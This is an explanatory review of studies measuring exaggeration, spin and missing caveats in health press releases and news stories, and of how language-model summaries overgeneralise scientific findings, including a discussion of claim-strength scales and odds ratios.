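# Exaggeration in press releases and science news compared with language model summaries

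## How exaggeration of research is defined and measured

In research on science communication, exaggeration means making a claim stronger or broader than it was in the original paper. A newspaper exaggerates if it says coffee prevents a disease when the study found only that coffee drinkers were less likely to have it. A press release exaggerates if it presents a result in mice as if it applied to patients. Researchers have counted such changes in press releases and news for well over a decade, and more recently in summaries by large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Whether models exaggerate more than people depends a good deal on how researchers count exaggeration, and the main studies of people and of models have counted it differently.

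### From the paper to the reader

Most research that reaches the public does so through a press release, a short announcement that a university or journal sends to journalists. Scientists and press officers usually draft it together, and the scientists approve it. Journalists who must write more stories in less time rely heavily on press releases. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) call them the dominant link between academia and the media in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*.

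A claim can become more exaggerated each time it is reported. In 2011, researchers published a correlation, in a sample of men, between levels of the brain chemical GABA and a form of impulsiveness. Riots broke out in Britain that August. The Press Association, a news agency, reported that a lack of GABA "spurs rioting", and The Sun wrote about a nose spray to stop drunken brawls. The research paper did not mention riots. Two of the researchers later worked on the 2014 study.

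More recently, people have begun to bypass the press office by pasting a paper or its abstract into a chatbot and asking for a summary. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) note in *Generics in science communication* that more and more people learn about findings this way. No scientist approves the summary, and often only one person reads it.

Developers build these models in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, most of it written by humans. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives in a similar manner. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, often by having people rate its answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. The model could learn to exaggerate at either stage, from the human writing or from the raters' preferences.

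Sampling temperature controls how randomly the software picks a trained model's next word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software draws one. Before drawing at temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "reduces" 60% and "may" 40%. At a temperature of 1 those chances stay the same, at 0.7 they become about 64% and 36%, and as the temperature approaches 0 the chance of "reduces" approaches 100%. A low temperature therefore makes output more repeatable, but not necessarily more cautious. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested ten models, some at 0 and others at 0.7, the value that many people assume ChatGPT uses.

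### The claim-strength scale

Sumner and colleagues, most of them at Cardiff University, collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, with the matching papers and 668 news stories. For studies that only observed people, and so could show a correlation but hardly a cause, they placed the main claim on a seven-point scale of claim strength:

1. no statement about a relation
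2. an explicit statement that there is no relation
3. correlational ("is associated with")
4. ambiguous ("is linked to")
5. conditional causal ("might increase")
6. can cause ("can increase")
7. unconditionally causal ("increases")

The researchers took statements from the abstract and discussion of each paper, and from the title and first two sentences of each press release and news story, since news writers put the main claim first. They rated each text by its strongest statement. A press release or news story counted as exaggerated if it was rated higher on the scale than the paper.

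They coded advice on four levels: none, implicit, explicit but addressed to someone other than the reader, such as doctors, and explicit to the reader or the general public. For studies of animals, cells or simulations, they coded the wording as openly non-human, implicitly human or explicitly human. For example, "a pregnant mother's stress" is implicitly human, because a mother may be a rat, while "a pregnant woman's stress" is explicitly human.

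The advice code has proved the weakest. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with three levels of advice instead of four and conceded that the definition is insecure. If a paper links chocolate to less disease and a press officer adds a warning not to eat too much, the warning counts as exaggerated advice, even though it makes the story more cautious.

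The seven-point scale only roughly matches what readers take away. In four experiments, Adams, Sumner and colleagues (2017), in *How readers understand causal and correlational expressions used in news headlines*, asked people to rate or rank headlines by how far one thing caused the other. Participants distinguished three groups. They put "increases" highest and "can increase" second, and did not consistently separate "might cause", "linked" and "associated with" in the lowest group. A press officer who changes "associated with" to "might cause" therefore moves the claim up two points on the scale but may change readers' understanding very little. Bratton and colleagues report that ignoring changes within the lowest group reduces the measured rates of exaggeration, but the association between press releases and news remains. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically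 Matched Paraphrases* (2022) also describes a shorter scale for automatic detection, with four values: no relation, correlation, conditional cause and cause.

Gershman and Ullman (2023), in *Causal implicatures from correlational statements*, found that people took "X is associated with an increased risk of Y" to mean that X causes Y. A journalist can therefore copy a paper's wording exactly and still leave readers believing in a cause. Because the scale measures wording, a score of "no exaggeration" does not mean that no readers were misled.

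The scale also combines causality and certainty in a single ranking. Changing a correlation to "might cause" adds causation but reduces certainty, and the result is ranked higher on the scale. In *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024) had annotators judge causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism separately. In one of their pairs, the paper reports a correlation between fathers talking about weight and adolescents dieting, while the retelling makes the more causal, broader and less certain claim that parents who talk to kids about weight could cause eating disorders.

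The finer coding lowered agreement between their annotators. On Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, they reached 0.21 for causality and 0.20 for generality, compared with an average of 0.88 for Sumner and colleagues' coders at Cardiff. However, the annotators were online workers with a degree in or near the field, while the Cardiff coders followed a long protocol and spent three to four hours on each paper and its coverage.

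### The overgeneralisation codes

Peters and Chin-Yee were after breadth: whom a conclusion covers, and when. They looked for three features in the statements of results.

- **Generics** are present-tense statements about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "statins reduce heart attacks". They leave open whether the writer means some, most or all.
- **Present tense** extends a result beyond the sample. "The drug lowered blood pressure" is about the people in the trial; "the drug lowers blood pressure" is about now and, by implication, everyone.
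- **Action-guiding claims** recommend something, as in "doctors should offer this therapy".

A text with at least one of these counts as generalised, and a text with none counts as restricted. A summary overgeneralises when it is generalised but its source text is restricted. In one case, the source paper found that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, at two stated weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the doses, the 26 weeks and the placebo comparison.

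Peters and Chin-Yee counted claims hedged with "suggests" or "may" as generalised, because the original researchers may have avoided even the hedged version for lack of evidence. Other researchers could choose differently, and in their 2026 experiment Peters and colleagues separated hedged claims from unhedged generics, because a hedge weakens what the writer commits to. Coders applied the codes consistently, with kappa ranging from 0.79 to 0.95.

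The study reports two totals that can differ. The first counts the summaries that broadened a restricted source text. The second subtracts the number of generalised source texts from the number of generalised summaries, so broadening and narrowing cancel out. Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, broadened 10 of 200 abstracts and narrowed 13, so it had no overall excess of generalised summaries.

### One finding under both schemes

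Suppose a study followed 3,000 office workers and its abstract reads, "Among the 3,000 office workers studied, regular napping was associated with lower blood pressure." This claim is correlational on the claim-strength scale. It is restricted under the overgeneralisation codes because it is in the past tense and names its sample. The table compares possible retellings with the original.

| Point on the claim-strength scale | Retelling | Stronger than the paper? (Sumner and colleagues) | Broader than the paper? (Peters and Chin-Yee) |
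|---|---|---|---|
| No statement | Researchers studied naps and blood pressure in 3,000 office workers. | No comparison possible | No |
| No relation | Napping is unrelated to blood pressure. | No | Yes |
| Correlational | Napping is associated with lower blood pressure. | No | Yes |
| Ambiguous | Napping is linked to lower blood pressure. | Yes | Yes |
| Conditional causal | Napping might lower blood pressure. | Yes | Yes |
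| Can cause | Napping can lower blood pressure. | Yes | Yes |
| Unconditionally causal | Napping lowers blood pressure. | Yes | Yes |
| Unconditionally causal, past tense | Napping lowered blood pressure in the 3,000 office workers. | Yes | No |

The correlational row and the last row matter most. "Napping is associated with lower blood pressure" keeps the paper's claim strength and loses its sample, so only the overgeneralisation codes catch it. "Napping lowered blood pressure in the 3,000 office workers" keeps the sample and invents a cause, which is arguably the worse mistake, and the overgeneralisation codes miss it. (The "no relation" row flatly contradicts the paper. Neither scheme has a code for plain error.)

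The two measures can also give different results for real summaries. One abstract in the 2025 study reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of obesity-related cancer among adults with obesity, while the summary by the model DeepSeek used "is associated". Peters and Chin-Yee list this change of tense as an overgeneralisation, but both versions get the same rating on the seven-point scale.

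There is some evidence that readers notice a change from "was" to "is", which is a reason to count it as exaggeration. Peters and colleagues had 432 people and two chatbots rate how broadly conclusions applied, on a five-point scale from "only to the people studied" to "all people". Past-tense versions scored a modest 0.36 points lower than generic present-tense ones, and hedged versions 0.30 lower. As they acknowledge, earlier work by Clelland and Haigh with lay readers found no such difference between past tense and generics. Changing the tense probably broadens a claim, but by less than changing correlation to cause strengthens it.

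Rates from the two schemes are therefore not comparable. News headlines are mostly in the present tense, while top medical journals tend to report results in the past tense, so many news stories would probably count as overgeneralised even if they don't exaggerate the strength of a claim.

### The source text as the standard

Both schemes compare a retelling with its source text and do not assess whether it is true. Sumner and colleagues were not experts in every field they covered, and experts disagree, so they did not judge whether a stronger claim was justified, only whether the paper had made it.

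These measures therefore miss exaggeration in the paper itself. If the napping study's abstract had contained the sentence "napping lowers blood pressure", every newspaper could have repeated it and been scored as faithful. Sumner and colleagues expect their rates to be underestimates for this reason. The overgeneralisation codes also miss some cases, because a text counts as generalised if it contains even one broad sentence. A summary therefore cannot count as broader than an abstract that already contains one, as 108 of the 200 abstracts did.

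The standard can also be too strict. Some papers are overcautious, and a press officer who words the result more firmly may be right. Sumner and colleagues accept this but assume it is rare, because pressure to publish leads authors to claim as much as they can defend. The problem is larger for generics. If many good trials show that statins reduce heart attacks, it is fair to tell a patient that "statins reduce heart attacks", and a sentence about what happened to the participants in one trial understates the evidence. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some broad claims are warranted and that the public wants to know what results mean for them now. They argue that a user who asks only for a summary of a text should get that text's claims. This seems right for "summarise this abstract" but less so for "what does this study mean for me?", which calls for some interpretation.

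Confident wording does not by itself show that a claim is overstated, because claim strength and evidence are separate matters, as *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) points out. Norms also differ by field. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), which used a language model as the judge, found the weakest claims in the humanities and social sciences and the strongest in the formal sciences, where proven results need no hedging. *RIGOURATE* (2026) scores claims against the evidence directly, using overstatement ratings from eight language models. However, these models may themselves tend to overstate claims, which could make their ratings less reliable.

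### Reading an odds ratio

Results from both schemes are often reported as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an outcome are the share of cases that have it divided by the share that do not. Suppose 20% of the summaries in one group contain exaggeration and 50% in another. The ratio of the rates is 50/20, or 2.5. The odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 in the first group and 0.5/0.5 = 1 in the second, so the odds ratio is 4.

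The odds ratio is close to the ratio of the rates when an outcome is rare, but can be much larger when it is common. Rates of 2% and 5% also have a ratio of 2.5, and their odds ratio is about 2.6. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* gives the example of a drug trial in which 85% of patients on the drug survive, compared with 70% on placebo. The odds ratio is 2.4, but patients on the drug are only 1.2 times as likely to survive.

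When an outcome is common, as exaggeration is, an odds ratio can be much larger than the ratio of the underlying rates. Sumner and colleagues found exaggerated causal claims in 81% of news stories when the press release had exaggerated and in 18% when it had not. The ratio of those rates is 4.5, but the reported odds ratio is 20. Peters and Chin-Yee compared model summaries with human ones, obtained an odds ratio of 4.85, and described the model summaries as "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations. That figure is too high if read as a ratio of rates. If 30% of the human summaries had contained a broad generalisation, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the model rate at about 68%, a little over twice the human rate.

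## How often press releases and news exaggerate research

The most widely repeated figures on human exaggeration come from Sumner and colleagues' (2014) Cardiff study of press releases from British universities. Among the press releases they could score, 40% gave stronger or more direct advice than the paper, 33% made a stronger causal claim, and 36% went further than the paper in applying research on animals, cells or simulations to people. The rates in news stories about the same research were broadly similar, at 36%, 39% and 47% respectively.

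Each of these percentages covers a different subset of the 462 releases. Of the 213 for which the paper, the release or a news story gave any advice, 85 exaggerated advice. Of the 182 on correlational research, 60 exaggerated a causal claim, and of the 105 on non-human studies, 38 exaggerated the relevance to people. If no release did more than one of these, 183 of the 462 (40%) exaggerated. If the three groups overlapped completely, only 85 (18%) did. The statement that "40% of press releases contained exaggerated advice" is therefore too broad. Sumner and colleagues make it in their abstract, and *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, a German study of medical news, repeats it.

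Most of the changes were small. A typical one replaced "related to" or "might increase" with "boosts". Rates ranged from 11% to 50% across universities.

### Other press offices

Journals' press releases exaggerate research less often than universities' do. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) applied the same coding to 534 releases that the Lancet, the BMJ, Science, Nature and four of Nature's sister journals issued in 2011. It found exaggerated advice in 23% of them, exaggerated causal claims in 21% and exaggerated relevance to people in 11%.

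Journal press releases contained less exaggeration than university ones, even though authors usually have less say in them. This is the opposite of what many scientists would expect, since they assume that authors restrain press officers. Sumner and colleagues suggest that journals face less pressure to compete, because there are few elite journals and reporters already check them on fixed publication dates. Journal press officers may also rely more on the text of the paper.

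Bratton and colleagues studied 348 releases from the same 20 universities, issued in the first halves of 2014 and 2015, and this time two people coded every text. The rate of causal exaggeration was 27%, and chance could explain the difference from the earlier 33%. The rate of exaggerated advice was 51%, but only 74 releases qualified for that analysis. The rate of exaggerated relevance to people fell to 21%, probably because most of these universities had by then pledged to mention animals in their releases about animal research.

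A separate team in Leiden found lower rates than in Britain. Schat, Bossema and colleagues (2018), in *Overdreven gezondheidsnieuws* ("Exaggerated health news"), coded 129 releases from Dutch universities and medical centres in 2015, along with 185 news stories. Of the 106 releases that claimed a cause or correlation, 21 (20%) exaggerated it, as did 40 of 142 news stories (28%). Part of the difference from Britain arose because the Dutch scale put "associated with" and "linked to" on the same level, so swapping one for the other did not count as exaggeration.

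In one of the Dutch cases, an exaggeration got past the scientists. A paper reported that people in creative occupations had Parkinson's disease less often, but the press release and the news stories claimed that creative work protects against the disease. When a fact-checker at the newspaper de Volkskrant called, one of the researchers said the news had misrepresented her results, since the paper described only a correlation. Causation might even run the other way, with early disease steering people away from creative jobs.

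Specialist medical news is not clearly better. The German study covered news on the website of the official journal for German physicians. Bratton and colleagues report that 45% of the headlines in that study made a stronger causal statement than the paper did.

### Spin that starts in the paper

Two teams judged the texts against the evidence instead of against the paper, and both found many of the problems already in the papers.

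In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012) looked for spin, meaning reporting that makes a treatment look better than the trial's data support. They took 70 releases about randomised trials from EurekAlert, a website that distributes science press releases, and compared each with the published trial. They found spin in the conclusions of 28 abstracts (40%), in 33 releases (47%) and in 21 of the 41 news items they could find (51%). The most common form of spin was failing to mention a main outcome that was not statistically significant.

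Most of this spin began in the scientists' abstracts. Spin appeared in 26 of the 28 releases about papers with spin in the abstract, compared with 7 of the other 42.

The spin also affected how readers judged the treatments. Assessors who read only the press releases thought the treatment was beneficial in 55 of the 70 trials, compared with 38 for assessors who read the full papers. Spin is harder to code than claim strength, and the reviewers agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.56.

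Haber, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles*, examined the 50 health studies whose news coverage people shared most on Facebook and Twitter in 2015, along with 64 news stories about them. Trained reviewers rated 70% of the studies low or very low in their ability to support a causal conclusion. They judged the causal language too strong for the evidence in 34% of the papers and 48% of the stories. Of the stories, 55% used stronger causal language than the paper they covered, 39% matched it and 6% used weaker language.

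Besides problems with causal language, the reviewers found that journalists had misreported the study's question, results, intervention or population in 58% of the stories. Most rates in this literature leave out such errors.

Haber and colleagues warn that their sample represents what people share, and probably not health research or health journalism as a whole. The sample can't show whether readers prefer to share overstated stories or whether popular topics, such as coffee, attract both weak studies and strong headlines.

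The highest figure comes from *Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention*, an analysis of 130 items in the health section of Google News. Its reviewers found at least one form of spin in 88% of them, and overgeneralisation or misleading extrapolation in 41%. Counting any one of many forms of spin raises the 88% figure. The researchers did not check whether the spin came from the journalist or the paper.

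### Headlines that leave out the mice

Most treatments that work in animals fail in people, so a reader who mistakes a mouse study for a human one is seriously misled. The British evidence on this kind of exaggeration comes from small samples. In the 2014 study's comparison of 48 releases and 115 news stories, 86% of stories exaggerated the relevance to people when the release had done so, and 10% when it had not. The odds ratio was 56, with a 95% confidence interval from 15 to 211, which shows a clear link of uncertain size. Among the journal releases, only one that exaggerated in this way received any news coverage, too few to analyse. Schat and colleagues found no cases in the Netherlands and wonder whether national norms about reporting animal experiments explain this.

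In *What's not in the news headlines or titles of Alzheimer disease articles?*, Triunfol and Gouveia (2021) collected 623 open-access papers on Alzheimer's disease that used mice and checked whether the headlines of the resulting news stories mentioned the mice. Of 1,535 headlines, 1,067 (70%) did not.

In 218 of the papers (35%), the scientists themselves left the mice out of the title. When the title mentioned mice, 46% of headlines did too, compared with 10% when it did not. Much of this gap comes from a single website, Alzforum, which lists new papers under their original titles, so the gap overstates how much journalists follow scientists. Once Triunfol and Gouveia removed headlines that copied the title word for word, the figures were 20% and 14%, a smaller but still statistically significant difference. Removing the copies also raised the share of headlines that left out the mice to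 83%.

A headline that doesn't mention mice is weaker evidence of exaggeration than the Cardiff codes require. Triunfol and Gouveia looked only at headlines, and a journalist may leave the animals out of a short headline but name them in the first sentence, though many people read no further than the headline.

### Measurements since 2024

Researchers have published few new measurements in the last three years, and none repeats the Cardiff design. The broadest is by Wührl and colleagues, who paired single sentences from papers in medicine, biology, psychology and computer science with sentences reporting the same findings in news stories or tweets. In 14% of the news pairs, a correlation or a statement of no relation became a causal claim. The news sentence was more certain than the paper's in 33% of the pairs and more general in 43%.

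The generality figure matters most for a comparison with language models, because the Cardiff and Leiden teams did not score how broadly a conclusion applied. However, 29% of the news retellings were less general than the paper, so the net shift towards broader claims was only 14 percentage points. The shift was much larger in tweets, of which 67% were more general than the paper and 17% were less general. Wührl and colleagues also left out pairs of almost identical sentences, so their sample contains a smaller share of faithful retellings than the news does. Their annotators often disagreed about generality.

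Eagle and Sherry (2026), in *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, examined 61 university releases about chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease found in people who have had repeated blows to the head. They scored each causal word 0 (such as "associated"), 1 (such as "suggests" or "linked") or 2 (such as "causes" or "increases"). The average score was higher in the release than in the paper's abstract in 39 of the 61 cases (64%).

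This is about twice the Cardiff rate for causal claims, but the method is much cruder. Any rise in the average score counts, however small. The word "increased" scores 2 even in a sentence that only reports increased levels of a protein. The release with the widest gap, which the researchers classed as "severe spin", contained only one word from their list. More than half of the releases came from Boston University, so the result may reflect one press office more than the field. Eight releases were markedly more cautious than their abstracts. The study supports the view that press releases on this disease lean towards causal wording, but the 64% figure is not a usable measure of how often they exaggerate.

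There is little evidence from outside health. *Communicating astrobiology and the search for life elsewhere* (2025) compares papers, press releases and news on possible life beyond Earth. Papers had the fewest speculations and promises in every category, and their rates were below 6% in five categories. This is similar to the pattern in medicine, though speculating about future discoveries is different from overstating a result.

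### Why the rates differ

The measured rate of exaggeration depends partly on how many levels the scale has, even when the texts are the same. *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* (Bossema, Burger and colleagues, 2019) pooled the British stories from 2011 with the Dutch ones and scored them on a five-point scale that put "associated with", "linked to" and "might cause" on one level. It found exaggeration in 27% of the stories, compared with 39% of the British stories on the seven-point scale. Some of the drop is due to the larger set of stories, 658 compared with 403 in the two original analyses of causal claims combined. The extra stories probably included many about experiments, where the papers had already made the strongest claim the scale allows and the news could not be scored as exaggerating it.

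The table gives the main rates. A dash means that the researchers did not measure the rate or had too few cases.

| What the researchers counted | Study | Press releases | News | News when the release did / did not exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger causal claim | Sumner and colleagues (2014), universities | 33% (60 of 182) | 39% of 261 | 81% / 18% |
| Stronger causal claim | Sumner and colleagues (2016), journals | 21% (35 of 164) | 38% of 233 | 80% / 26% |
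| Stronger causal claim | Bratton and colleagues | 27% of 154 | 49% of 237 | 82% / 16% |
| Stronger causal claim | Schat and colleagues | 20% (21 of 106) | 28% (40 of 142) | 92% / 6% |
| Stronger causal claim, five-point scale | Bossema and colleagues | – | 27% (178 of 658) | – |
| Stronger causal claim, paired sentences | Wührl and colleagues | – | 14% of about 500 | – |
| More causal wording on average | Eagle and Sherry | 64% (39 of 61) | – | – |
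| Stronger advice | Sumner and colleagues (2014), universities | 40% (85 of 213) | 36% of 360 | 58% / 17% |
| Stronger advice | Sumner and colleagues (2016), journals | 23% (56 of 247) | 27% of 411 | 46% / 25% |
| Stronger advice | Bratton and colleagues | 51% of 74 | 55% of 248 | 49% / 60% |
| Non-human results applied to people | Sumner and colleagues (2014), universities | 36% (38 of 105) | 47% of 115 | 86% / 10% |
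| Non-human results applied to people | Sumner and colleagues (2016), journals | 11% of 112 | – | – |
| Non-human results applied to people | Bratton and colleagues | 21% of 117 | 33% of 129 | 72% / 9% |
| No mention of mice in the headline | Triunfol and Gouveia | – | 70% (1,067 of 1,535) | – |
| Broader claim, paired sentences | Wührl and colleagues | – | 43% of about 500 | – |
| Spin in reports of trials | Yavchitz and colleagues | 47% (33 of 70) | 51% (21 of 41) | 100% / 13% |
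| Any spin | *Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention* | – | 88% of 130 | – |
| Causal language too strong for the evidence | Haber and colleagues | – | 48% (31 of 64) | – |

Studies with similar methods found fairly similar causal rates for press releases, from 20% to 33% in the first four rows. Study design mostly explains the outliers. Wührl and colleagues' 14% is low partly because their pairs included findings that the paper already presented as causal, which could not be made more causal. The 88% for Google News is high because an item counted if it contained any one form of spin.

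Rates of exaggerated advice vary too much to give a typical figure. Schat and colleagues, who counted only explicit advice, found exaggeration in just 7% of the press releases and 10% of the news stories that gave such advice.

### The link between releases and news

News stories exaggerate causal claims more often when the press release does, and this is the most consistent finding in this research. In all four samples, at least 80% of news stories exaggerated when the release had, and at most 26% did when it had not.

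The link did not hold for advice when Bratton and colleagues tested it again. News stories exaggerated advice in 49% of cases when the release had done so and in 60% when it had not, a difference that could easily be chance. Bratton and colleagues attributed this to their insecure definition of advice. Their selection of cases may also have contributed, because a case in which neither the paper nor the release gave advice entered the analysis only if a news story added some. This rule adds exaggerated stories to the group whose releases did not exaggerate, which hides part of any real link. The 2014 study had the same rule but also counted implicit advice, so more cases would have qualified through the paper or the release.

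The link between exaggeration in press releases and in news is a correlation, even where it is strong. The researchers compared existing texts and did not change any press releases to see how journalists would respond. A press officer and a journalist may independently write the same causal headline about a paper on coffee and heart disease, or a scientist may make the same bold remark to both.

Press releases probably do influence the news, since journalists copy from them. Bossema and colleagues found a quote from the press release in 64% of the British news stories and 35% of the Dutch ones, while only about 7% in either country had a new quote from an independent expert. Schat and colleagues noticed while coding that stories often reproduced the release word for word, including any exaggeration.

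In the two British samples from 2011, journal press releases exaggerated causal claims less often than university releases (21% against 33%), but the news stories that followed exaggerated at almost the same rate (38% against 39%). If releases were the main cause of exaggeration in the news, the stories that followed journal releases should have exaggerated less often. The comparison doesn't rule out releases as the main cause, because the samples covered different research and the news rates are imprecise (the journal figure could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 51%). It does suggest that journalists add some of the exaggeration themselves.

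A firmer answer requires an experiment that randomly assigns the wording of releases. The Cardiff group has since run such a trial, and Bratton and colleagues say its results followed a similar pattern.

### What journalists add

When a university press release in the 2014 study did not exaggerate the paper's findings, 17% of news stories still exaggerated the advice, 18% exaggerated the causal claim and 10% exaggerated the relevance to people. For journal press releases, the rates for advice and causal claims were both about 25%. In the Netherlands, the rate for causal claims was 6%. These are the best estimates of how often journalists add exaggeration themselves, although a story may also take it from another newspaper or an interview with the scientist.

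Most releases are faithful, so even a low rate of exaggeration in the stories based on them can produce many exaggerated stories. In the 2014 study, 92 stories followed a release with an exaggerated causal claim and 169 followed one without. Multiplying these counts by the published rates gives roughly 75 exaggerated stories in the first group and 30 in the second, so about 30% of the exaggerated causal claims in the news went beyond a faithful release. These figures are approximate because the published rates adjust for several stories sharing one release. In the Dutch data, the share was 15% (6 of 40).

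For journal releases, the same calculation gives about 45% for causal claims and more than 75% for advice. Sumner and colleagues concluded in 2016 that the press release appears to be the main source of exaggeration in the news. Their figures support this only narrowly for causal claims, and suggest that journalists are the main source of exaggerated advice.

Journalists also correct some releases. In the 2014 study, about one in five stories did not repeat an exaggerated causal claim, and about two in five did not repeat exaggerated advice. Bossema and colleagues found that a new quote in itself made no difference, but stories that quoted an outside expert exaggerated less often (6 of 46, or 13%) than stories that did not quote one (172 of 612, or 28%). The expert may have talked the journalist out of a causal claim, or journalists who call experts may be more careful anyway.

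## Missing limitations, and whether exaggeration wins coverage

A press release can also mislead by leaving out a paper's caveats, which are stated limitations such as "this study cannot show cause". A release that repeats the paper's claim word for word but drops every caveat will still score as faithful on the claim-strength scale, so researchers have counted caveats separately.

### How rarely caveats appear

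Few press releases contain caveats. In 2016 Sumner and colleagues pooled their university and journal samples, a total of 996 releases. Only 14% of the releases on correlational research had a caveat about cause (62 of 428), and 15% of those with explicit advice had a caveat about it (29 of 188). There were fewer than five caveats about applying animal or cell research to people, too few to analyse.

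News stories contained caveats about as often as press releases did, at 18% for causal claims and 14% for advice. When a release had a caveat about a causal claim, 46% of the stories had one too, compared with 10% when it did not. The figures for advice were 47% and 9%. Journalists drop about half of the caveats in releases, but they also add some. Assuming that each release in the news led to the same number of stories, roughly half of the causal caveats in the news were in stories whose release had none.

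The pattern is similar outside Britain. *The association between quality measures of medical university press releases* (Winters, Larsson and colleagues, 2019) examined 170 releases from medical universities in Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Britain and the United States, along with 496 news stories. The most important limitations of the research being reported appeared in 21% of the releases and 21% of the stories. When a release mentioned them, 48% of stories did too, compared with 11% when it did not.

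Many of these journalists seem not to have looked beyond the release. When the release gave figures for the results, 82% of stories did too, compared with only 6% when it gave none, although the journalists could presumably have found figures in the paper.

*Risk messages relating to fertility and pregnancy* describes a press release that left out an important caveat. Researchers found that children did better on cognitive tests if their mothers had eaten nuts during pregnancy, but only one of the improvements remained statistically significant after full adjustment for other differences between the families. The study's paper made this clear, but the press release didn't mention it. Three of the 17 news reports went further and mentioned learning difficulties and very high IQs, which were in neither the paper nor the release but came from a quote by one of the researchers.

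There is at least one exception. *Health Information Discrepancies Between Internet Media and Scientific Papers* found that web news about omega-3 supplements reported limitations fairly well and warned readers about risks more often than the scientific papers did. Writers may take more care when readers can buy the product the same day.

### Whether exaggeration wins coverage

The usual explanation for exaggeration and missing caveats in press releases is that cautious releases are too dull to get coverage. Sumner and colleagues tested this by checking whether each release led to at least one news story.

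| What the release contained | Sample | Coverage with it | Coverage without it | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated causal claim | Universities | 57% of 60 | 50% of 122 | −9 to 22 |
| Exaggerated causal claim | Journals | 66% of 35 | 49% of 129 | −1 to 35 |
| Exaggerated advice | Universities | 59% of 85 | 52% of 128 | −6 to 21 |
| Exaggerated advice | Journals | 34% of 56 | 53% of 191 | −34 to −5 |
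| Non-human results applied to people | Universities | 50% of 38 | 43% of 67 | −13 to 27 |
| Caveat about cause | Both | 63% of 62 | 47% of 366 | 3 to 29 |
| Caveat about advice | Both | 48% of 29 | 56% of 159 | −28 to 12 |

In the university sample, exaggerated releases got slightly more coverage in all three comparisons, but none of the differences was significant. Releases with exaggerated causal claims also had no more stories per release (2.7 against 2.8). Sumner and colleagues also found no significant link between how often a university exaggerated and how often its releases made the news.

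They concluded that neither sample gives evidence that exaggeration wins coverage. That is fair for advice, since journal releases with exaggerated advice got less coverage, but it is less convincing for causal claims. In the two samples combined, 57 of 95 releases with an exaggerated causal claim got coverage (60%), compared with 124 of 251 without one (49%). Chance could still explain this gap, but only just, so exaggerated causal claims may well bring a modest increase in coverage.

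Press releases with caveats about cause got more news coverage, although press officers fear that caveats reduce it. However, press officers may include caveats mainly when they already expect a story to do well. Comparing coverage of exaggerated and unexaggerated releases has a similar problem. If press officers exaggerate dull papers to rescue them, the comparison will hide a real benefit of exaggeration, and if they exaggerate exciting papers because they get carried away, it will show a benefit that isn't there.

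### The randomised trial

Randomly assigning changes in wording avoids this problem. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) did this with 312 health releases from nine British press offices at universities, journals and research funders. The offices sent in their drafts just before release, and the researchers randomly assigned each draft to one of four groups.

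For the first group, the researchers suggested matching the headline and main claim to the evidence, using "may increase" or "is associated with" for observational studies and "increases" or "can increase" for experiments. For the second, they suggested adding a sentence about causation, for example that an observational study cannot show that wine caused the extra cancer risk. The third group received both suggestions, and the control group received an irrelevant one, such as replacing "beverage" with "drink". Press offices could accept, edit or reject any suggestion.

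The effect on the news was small. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had suggested press release wording that matched the evidence, and in 52% when they had not. This difference was significant, but it came entirely from the group that received both changes (62%). With the wording change alone, the figure was 49%, slightly below the 52% for the controls. The main claims in the stories hardly changed (62% against 60%), and the rise in sentences about causation from 10% to 15% could be due to chance.

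One reason is that the releases barely differed between the groups. Many drafts were already cautious, and press offices rejected some of the suggestions. Among releases on observational studies, 91% had a cautious main claim in the groups that received wording suggestions, compared with 82% in the others.

Adams and colleagues therefore also compared releases by their final wording, regardless of group. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release's headline did and 32% when it did not. A sentence about causation appeared in 20% of stories when the release contained one and in under 1% when it did not. These differences are much larger, but this comparison was not randomised, and careful press offices may promote the kind of research that journalists report carefully.

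Coverage was the same, at 55%, with and without the wording suggestions, but this doesn't rule out that cautious wording reduces coverage. If only nine releases in 100 differ in wording, and caution halved the chance of coverage for those nine, the overall rate would fall by about three points. A sample of 312 releases is far too small to detect that difference.

The trial tested caveats better, because 40% of releases in the groups with suggested caveats included a caveat about causation, compared with 17% in the other groups. Coverage was 53% in the groups with suggested caveats and 56% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance or to the caveats. If 23 extra caveats per 100 releases reduced coverage by three points, each caveat would lower a release's chance of coverage by about 13 points. Comparing releases by their final wording gives the opposite result, with coverage for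 66% of those with the caveat and 52% of those without it. Caveats probably don't reduce coverage much, but the trial can't rule out a moderate reduction.

### Fewer overstatements after 2014

The drafts in the trial were more cautious than the same offices' earlier releases. Under 10% of their 2014 and 2015 releases on observational studies had an explicit caveat about causation, compared with over 30% of the trial drafts before the researchers suggested any changes. Press officers may have taken more care because they knew researchers would read the drafts, or the offices that volunteered may already have been becoming more cautious.

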